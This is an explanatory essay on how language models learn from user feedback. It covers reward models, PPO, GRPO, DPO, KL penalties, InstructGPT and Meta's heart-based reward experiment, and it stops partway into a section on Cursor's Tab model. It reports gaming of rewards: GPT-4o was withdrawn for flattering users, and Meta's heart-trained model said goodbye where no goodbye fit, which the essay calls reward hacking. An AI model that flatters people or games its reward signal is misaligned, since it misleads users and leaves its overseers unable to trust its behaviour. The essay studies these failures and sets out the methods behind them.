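# Reinforcement learning from user interaction and how its data limits what a model can learn

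## What does it mean for a model to learn from its users?

Reinforcement learning from user interaction means training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on how people respond to its output. A response may be a click on the thumbs-down button, a complaint typed into the chat, or a suggested edit that a programmer keeps. Companies collect these responses, turn them into scores, and adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. The practice belongs to a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

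### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Training on feedback depends on this variation, because a score can only favour one answer over another if the model produces more than one.

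The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers in current models. Training means changing those numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a company runs the model on web pages, books and code, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says this stage usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of text.

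Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difference by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

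This further training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, is called fine-tuning. It usually starts with imitation, in which the model trains on questions paired with good answers and learns to produce similar answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 such examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and needs a score for whatever answer the model gives, rather than a good answer to copy.

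Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on the temperature. At first the policy is random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many trials, the policy shifts towards turning the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more reward.

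For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a whole response. The policy, π, gives each possible response a probability. A rollout is a complete response sampled during training, and its reward, r, is the number it receives. Unlike the thermostat, which learns its task from scratch, the language model has already been through pretraining and usually some fine-tuning, and can write a fluent answer to almost anything. This is the starting model, and its policy is π0.

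OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training cycle in which the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A formula converts the ratings into small changes to the weights, usually with a penalty for moving too far from π0.

### What happens to one thumbs-down

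Suppose a user asks a chatbot to convert an oven temperature of 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius. The chatbot answers 190, but the correct figure is about 177. The user presses thumbs-down.

Pressing the button creates a record but doesn't change the model at that moment. The record includes more than the press itself. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that trained staff review feedback together with the surrounding chats. A company may later use the record in a training run, or may never use it.

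A user's recorded question and thumbs-down can each help train the next model. The question can become a prompt for that model to practise on. The thumbs-down can become evidence about which answers users dislike, which is commonly used to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts the reward the response would earn. A single rating adds almost nothing to the reward model, but training on a great many ratings lets it score responses that no user has seen.

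The reward model has to score new responses because the training run produces them. The model under training might answer the oven question several times, with 177, 180 and 190 among its answers. The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the highest-scoring ones more likely. The original wrong answer may not appear among them. Responses generated by the same version of the model that is learning from them are called on-policy data, and most of this kind of training depends on what that version produces.

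The new version still has to pass the company's checks. At OpenAI these include automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and hours of conversation with in-house experts. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the others keep the old one, and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. User feedback can therefore count twice, as a reward during training and as evidence when the company decides what to release. These checks can fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

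In the year before that, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, so users probably waited weeks or months between a complaint and a new version. Everyone gets the new version, and the person with the burnt cake can't find out whether that thumbs-down contributed to it. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, complained of "very little transparency" about what companies do with such data.

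### Learning within a conversation and learning in the weights

The user could have typed "that's wrong, check the formula" instead, and the chatbot might well have replied with 177. In one sense the model would have learned something, but only its input text would have changed, while its weights stayed the same.

At every turn, the chat software combines the whole conversation into one text, with markers to show who wrote what, and the model computes its next response from all of it. In an example from Lambert, a user asks a chatbot instructed to talk like a pirate how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and it answers "Oh just 6". When the user asks whether it is sure, the model's input contains the pirate instruction, the first question, the answer and the new question, in that order. A correction also becomes part of this text and makes some continuations more probable than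 others. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became a common way to adapt models around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. The correction affects only responses computed from that text, so a second user who asks about the oven in a fresh chat is as likely as before to get the answer 190.

Memory features make it harder to tell training on a user's chats from using them as context. Gemini, for instance, can draw on a user's earlier chats to personalise a new one, so a correction may seem to have changed the model when the software has only given it more material to work from. Chats can be used as context without being used for training. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google stops training its models on their future chats unless they send feedback, but Gemini still uses the last 24 hours of chat as context for its replies.

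When someone deletes a chat, the text is removed, and Anthropic promises in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) not to use the deleted conversation for future training. But deletion does not undo the changes that any earlier training on the chat made to a model's weights. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a company may go on benefiting from data it no longer holds, through models it trained earlier.

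### The three inputs

A training run of this kind has three things to work with: the starting model, the prompts or tasks, and the feedback.

The starting model supplies the responses, so if π0 practically never produces a correct conversion, there is no correct conversion to reward. How much a company can get out of a given starting model depends partly on its skill. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in two versions with mostly the same pretraining. Better training after that stage raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48. Lambert thinks such training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and wrote in the 2026 lecture that "base models determine the ceiling". In the same lecture, Lambert leaves open whether much larger runs of reinforcement learning also teach new abilities.

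Prompts determine which tasks the model is trained on. They usually come from a fixed collection, about 100,000 for InstructGPT and about 10,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, and the model's response to one prompt doesn't affect which comes next. Conversations with users are an obvious source of prompts because they record real requests. A chat can therefore be useful for training even if the user never reacts to anything in it. But a task that nobody brings to the chatbot will be missing from these prompts unless the company adds it from elsewhere.

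Feedback determines which responses count as better, and it can come from different sources. The thumbs-down in the oven example is explicit user feedback. User feedback can also be implicit, as when a programmer keeps a suggested edit or someone rephrases a question and asks it again. Its great strength is that it comes from people who needed the answer, but they often can't tell whether the answer was right. If the user in the oven example had never baked the cake, they might have given the answer of 190 a thumbs-up.

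Annotator feedback comes from people paid to judge responses under written guidelines. In Lambert's example, an annotator sees two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing"; the other says that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around and came home safely. The annotator picks the better one, and thousands of such choices train a reward model. Annotators have time to check a fact such as an oven temperature, but they won't be using the answer themselves. Each human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and companies now give much of the work to other language models, which Lambert prices at under a cent per judgement. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model judgements are consistent but biased.

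A verifier is a program that checks a result directly, without relying on judgement. For example, it may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against its tests. For the oven question, a verifier would need only a line of arithmetic to reject 190 every time, whatever the user thought of that answer. The same method would not work for an answer about the moon landing.

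Companies combine these sources. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response. It says the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

### When companies may train on a conversation

Users have some say over whether their conversations are used for training. King and colleagues examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. They found no clear way to opt out in Amazon's or Meta's policies. In September 2026, Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still trained on users' chats by default.

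OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and tasks in Codex, its coding tool, unless the user opts out, but it doesn't train on Temporary Chats. Google also offers temporary chats, in addition to its Keep Activity setting. Before a policy change in 2025, Anthropic trained on chats only if users expressly agreed. The new policy required existing users to accept or refuse training by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while King and colleagues count it as a switch to training by default. Even if users refuse, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules.

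Users who opt out of training could easily miss the exception for feedback buttons. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Google's exception covers the last 24 hours of chats, and Anthropic also reserves the right to train on conversations that come with feedback. Providers typically exclude business customers' data unless those customers opt in. The conversations used for training therefore come largely from consumers who left a setting unchanged or pressed a feedback button, and they may not represent the full range of work that people do with these models.

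The claim that the later model can be no better than what went into it combines several claims, some of which may be true and others false. A model might learn to solve problems that its starting version never solved, or it might only become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It might outdo the people who rated it, or only get better at pleasing them. Even a very large number of thumbs-downs might provide much less information about good answers than one would expect from their number. In what sense do the starting model, the prompts and the feedback limit the result?

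## How does a reward change what the model does?

A reward is only a number attached to output the model has already produced. How training uses that number largely determines what the starting model, the prompts and the feedback each contribute.

### One training step

Suppose we ask the starting model to convert 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius, and it answers 190 with probability 0.70, 180 with probability 0.25 and the correct 177 with probability 0.05. These answers earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with partial credit for 180 because it is close enough for most cakes. The training software samples four responses and gets 190, 190, 180 and 177.

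The four responses have an average reward of 0.75. A response's advantage is its reward minus this average, so each 190 has an advantage of −0.75, 180 has 0.25 and 177 has 1.25. The software then adjusts the weights to make 177 more probable, 180 slightly more probable and 190 less probable. It does this for a batch of prompts at once, samples new responses from the adjusted model, and repeats the process, often thousands of times.

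The rule for adjusting the weights is the policy gradient. If θ stands for the weights and J for the average reward, then

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log πθ(y|x) ]

Here E is the average over prompts x and over responses y sampled from the model, and A(x, y) is the response's advantage. The term ∇ log πθ(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the probability of y fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged.

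Lambert derives the formula from the average reward, which for one prompt is the sum of π(y|x)·r(x, y) over all possible responses. Only π depends on the weights. A small change in π equals π times the change in log π, so the gradient is also an average over responses that the model samples, and the software can estimate it from a handful of rollouts. The estimate requires only the reward's value, so the reward can come from a click, a contractor's opinion or a unit test. Subtracting a baseline, such as the model's usual reward, doesn't alter the gradient's expected value, but it makes estimates from few samples much less erratic.

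What the model learns depends heavily on which responses it samples. Averaged over many samples, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage. The starting model's average reward is 0.35, so the push is 0.25 × 0.65, or about 0.16, for 180, and 0.05 × 1.65, or about 0.08, for 177. The best answer, 177, gets the weaker push at first because the model rarely samples it. About one time in four, all four samples will be 190, so every advantage will be zero and the model will learn nothing from the question.

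### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds two things to this basic procedure. Training software often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and the later updates can change the model too much. PPO stops updating a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the intended direction. PPO also trains another large network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in a response, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

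*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which saves a lot of memory by omitting the value model. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, as in the oven example, then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. The oven advantages become −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. DeepSeek applied the method to a model with 7 billion weights, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

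Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response has an advantage of 2.6 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but 1 if half the group is correct. The division also magnifies rare failures on questions the model nearly always gets right, and Lambert reports a proposal to drop it for that reason. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the last one, the update penalizes all ten steps.

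### From comparisons to a reward

To turn annotators' choices between two responses into rewards, companies commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would mean that people choose 177 over 190 about 88 times in 100.

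Fitting a reward model runs this calculation in reverse. Developers often take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, they adjust the copy to increase log σ(r_winner − r_loser). Choices that the reward model gets wrong change it much more than those it already predicts with confidence.

A reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding the same amount to all of those rewards changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that training should ideally reach. The size of the difference between two rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one response, not how much better it is. A dangerous mistake that most annotators overlook may therefore lower the reward less than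 a clumsy sentence that they all dislike. If annotators tend to prefer agreement, responses that agree with the user will get higher rewards too.

### How far the model may move

Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

average reward − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π0)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) over responses from the trained policy, π. It is zero when π matches the starting model, π0, and it grows as π favours responses that π0 rarely gave. The optimisation pressure, η, sets how much weight reward gets relative to this divergence. When η is high, a small gain in reward can justify a large change from the starting model.

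Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for the kind of response it learned from, and a policy trained on reward alone may end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the second problem can occur even if the scores are perfect, because without the penalty the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

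With the penalty, the ideal policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(η·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its starting probability times exp(η·r), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Papers often leave out Z and write π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(η·r(x, y)), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

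The proof starts by multiplying the objective by η, which doesn't change which policy maximizes it. The result is the average of η·r − log(π/π0) over responses from π. Since η·r is the logarithm of exp(η·r), this equals the average of log(π0·exp(η·r) / π). By the definition of π*, π0·exp(η·r) equals Z·π*, so the scaled objective is log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

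*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole attempts at multi-step tasks. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence. The starting policy serves as the earlier belief, and exp(η·r) as the evidence.

Papers that use this formula define β differently. Rafailov et al. and Korbak et al. use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/η, while *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for η itself. A β of 0.1 therefore means η = 10 in the earlier papers and η = 0.1 in the later one, a hundredfold difference in pressure. The scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as doubling η.

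### The oven question at two pressures

Applied to the three oven answers, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Probability at η = 1 | Probability at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 177 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

At η = 1, the products are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.72 and 0.05 × 7.39, or about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. They add up to 1.75, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the table. The average reward rises from 0.35 at the start to 0.81 at η = 1 and 1.75 at η = 3.

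At η = 1 the wrong answer, 190, is still the most probable, although people would choose 177 over it 88 times in 100. In the starting model, 190 was 14 times as probable as 177. The rewards multiply the odds of 177 against 190 by about 7.4, so 190 is still roughly 1.9 times as probable. At η = 3 they multiply those odds by 7.4 cubed, or about 403, and the initial lead of 190 no longer matters much.

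An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability can have nearly the same effect. If the answer 177 had started at one in a million, with the rest of its original probability going to 180, training at η = 3 would raise the probability of 177 to only about 6 in 100,000.

In this formula, r ranks the answers that π0 can produce. The formula applies only to prompts in the training set, because the objective covers no others. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how changes to its weights carry over to them. Real training only approximates π*, and according to Shapira and colleagues, algorithms such as PPO do so when they run nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. Whether real training can also produce answers that were effectively missing from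 π0 is an empirical question.

The penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference model, which the developers choose and can change. DeepSeek tried a version of GRPO that makes the newly trained model the reference at the start of each round. In the ideal case, with unchanged rewards, three rounds at η = 1 produce the same model as one round at η = 3. If a company trains each update from the previous one, its model could therefore move far from the original, even with a strong penalty each time.

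### DPO: training on comparisons directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward as (1/η)·log(π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The predicted preference therefore depends only on the trained policy and the starting one. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

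In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's output with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO's won 57%. But DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If the model develops a new bad habit during training, the set contains no examples of it.

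### InstructGPT as evidence

OpenAI tested the whole procedure on GPT-3 before it built ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and a collection of prompts that came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors wrote the good answers for the imitation stage. They also ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a separate set of 33,000, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings, then ran PPO with a KL penalty on 31,000 customer prompts.

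The customers supplied prompts but no ratings, so InstructGPT is evidence about learning from annotator feedback. It can't show whether user clicks would have worked as well.

The researchers evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3.

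These figures combine the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. A better test of reinforcement learning is to compare InstructGPT with a 175-billion-weight model trained only by imitation. InstructGPT won 73% of those comparisons. It also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. It did so in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3.

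The contractors may have preferred InstructGPT because it was trained to please them. To test this, the researchers hired a second group that had produced no training data, and it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of the held-out contractors 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. That seems close to the most one could expect, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the original contractors and the second group came from the same hiring platforms, and neither group consisted of the customers who had written the prompts.

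The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage reversed most of this decline, and worked better than a larger KL penalty.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains InstructGPT's gains as "unlocking" abilities GPT-3 already had. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which left little room to teach new skills. This fits the reweighting formula well, since GPT-3 could already write helpful answers among many other continuations, and training made the helpful ones more probable. The effect also spread beyond the training prompts, as InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though over 96% of the data was in English.

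### What has changed since 2022

Developers still sample responses, score them and adjust the weights, but the scores now often come from something other than a learned reward model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that it left out a learned reward model because such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. Another reasoning system, *K2-Think* (2025), was trained on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, code, science and logic.

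Many researchers now use rubrics for questions without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, with negative weights for faults. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) defines the reward as the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. A rubric for explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old might give 3 points for saying that the astronauts came home, 2 for mentioning the rocket, and −2 for using difficult words. A response that does all three would earn (3 + 2 − 2) / 5, or 0.6. A rubric with correctness as its only criterion gives the same reward as a verifier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which a mixture of verifier and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

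The KL penalty has become less common. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models switch it off. Some rubric experiments do the same, including those in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). But *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports runs that keep the penalty, with a weight of 0.1.

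Removing the penalty is equivalent to making η infinite. In theory, the model then puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, which is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. Real runs usually stop well short of that because the updates are small and limited in number. The starting model still matters in these runs because the earliest samples all come from π0.

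## How do clicks, reactions and kept edits become rewards?

In the oven example, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 were given. A product's logs contain only events, such as a user putting a heart on a message, pressing a key to accept a line of code, or deleting an edit an hour later. The company has to decide which events count, how much reward each one gets, and how to treat the far more common case in which the user did nothing.

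Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor built around language models, have both described how they turned user behaviour into rewards. Meta used past reactions to train a reward model. Cursor gives users the current version of its model and treats their behaviour as the reward for what that version did. Both accounts come from the companies' employees and use data that outsiders can't check.

### Why Meta chose hearts

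People who use Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response to add a heart to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more of these hearts. They wanted feedback from users because paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote and may not want what users want.

The signal had to be common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To test the last requirement, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The same rise in thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. For a user with a 50% chance of being active, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%.

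That is a small advantage for hearts over thumbs-ups, and it doesn't show that better responses caused either the hearts or the return visits. Friendly people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but not for temperament. Han and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They argued for hearts partly because the responses that received them tended to be positive and encouraging.

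### Training a model to predict hearts

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of responses, which also limits how much a model can learn from each response. A reward model trained on the raw logs could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore assembled a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, which is a hundred times the natural share. Collecting that many hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million responses.

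Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The reward model, P[Love], is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and a new last layer, which outputs the probability p that a response will get a heart. Training raises log p for responses with hearts and log(1 − p) for the others. The extra hearts in the data make these probabilities too high but should leave the ranking of responses mostly unchanged.

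Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain their choice. A user who leaves a heart is reacting to a single response, and their mood or the subject may influence them more than anything the chatbot wrote. Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single responses could still train a useful reward model. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 if the annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred responses than one trained on full pairs.

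This test was easier than the real task because its labels still came from comparisons, so every prompt was equally likely to produce a 1 or a 0. But hearts are much more common in some conversations than in others. Users gave them especially in chats about personal writing, recommendations or their bond with the AI, and often to end a conversation warmly.

P[Love]'s accuracy has the same weakness. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, it ranked a random response with a heart above a random one without about 85% of the time. It could achieve much of this accuracy by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

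A comparison of ten earlier versions of the chatbot avoids this problem. The researchers had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged its P[Love] scores, and compared these averages with how the heart rate had changed when Meta tried each version on users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Ten versions is a small sample, and by a standard calculation the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.80 and 0.99. Even so, P[Love] clearly predicted well which versions users would give more hearts.

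But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to score well on P[Love], so the result is little evidence of how reliable the scores remain once a model is trained to raise them. The researchers also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and expected it to improve only tone or style.

### The live test

The researchers started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while P[Love] had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The paper calls the resulting models baseline, moderate and aggressive, respectively.

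The training method was simpler than PPO or GRPO. For each prompt, the software sampled four responses, picked the one with the highest reward and trained the model towards it, with a KL penalty to limit drift. A run took about 10,000 updates and lasted one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three models. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

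| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of one heart per 1,000 responses (0.1%), the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. The moderate model would get 97 more and the aggressive one 280 more. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the moderate model runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, so its real effect could be close to zero. For the aggressive model, the interval runs from 187 to 374. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user may give several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

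The paper reports that the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the loss. The aggressive model's gap of 0.25 from the baseline means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response roughly 56% of the time, and the moderate model's gap of 0.07 means about 52%. Han and colleagues describe the method as raising hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own figures show a modest loss of both.

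### Why "bye" paid

The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with a goodbye and good wishes. The researchers also scored a response in which a model trained on hearts answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

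This habit came from the training data. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot is likely to say goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. P[Love] was trained only to predict hearts, and the word "bye" helped it do that whether or not users liked the word itself.

Reinforcement learning turned that correlation into an incentive to say goodbye. The model can always write "bye", even though it can't make a user satisfied and ready to leave. If one of four otherwise similar responses ended with a farewell, P[Love] would tend to score it highest, and the model would learn to write more like it. This reward hacking grew as the weight on P[Love] rose.

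The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. They rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses, and if the additional ones earned hearts at twice the average rate, as earlier ones had, they would add only about 2% to the total. The researchers attribute most of the gain to a more cheerful tone. In one example, a user said thanks and the baseline response wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the higher-scoring response added "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length hardly changed.

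Hearts were chosen partly because they were linked with users coming back, and the goodbyes worked against that aim. The live test measured hearts rather than return visits, so it can't show whether people who received an early goodbye were less likely to return. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the response also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

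### Why valid refusals scored badly

A user who asks for something dangerous and gets a refusal is unlikely to respond with a heart. Without one, the refusal enters the data with a label of 0, as a dull or useless answer would. P[Love] therefore gave some proper refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter out the examples that caused this with a simple safety classifier, but it made little difference. They kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

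That only partly worked. Safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate model, and tripling the weight on P[Love] did not increase them further. Unnecessary refusals fell slightly, from 14.9% to 13.8% in the moderate model and 14.6% in the aggressive one. The paper gives no error margins for these figures, so the differences may be partly due to chance. But any signal of immediate satisfaction, not just hearts, will tend to count against a response that rightly disappoints someone.

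Another Meta team gave user behaviour a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five events: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and the user continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations, and only to help select good responses for the character model to imitate.

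Annotators' preferences provided the main reward because the user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering. Nie and colleagues call how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open research question. A reward for continued conversation would discourage unnecessary goodbyes, but it would also favour whatever keeps people talking, even when they would be better off stopping.

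### Cursor Tab and the price of a rejected suggestion

Cursor gets much more frequent feedback from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so it also has to learn when to show nothing.

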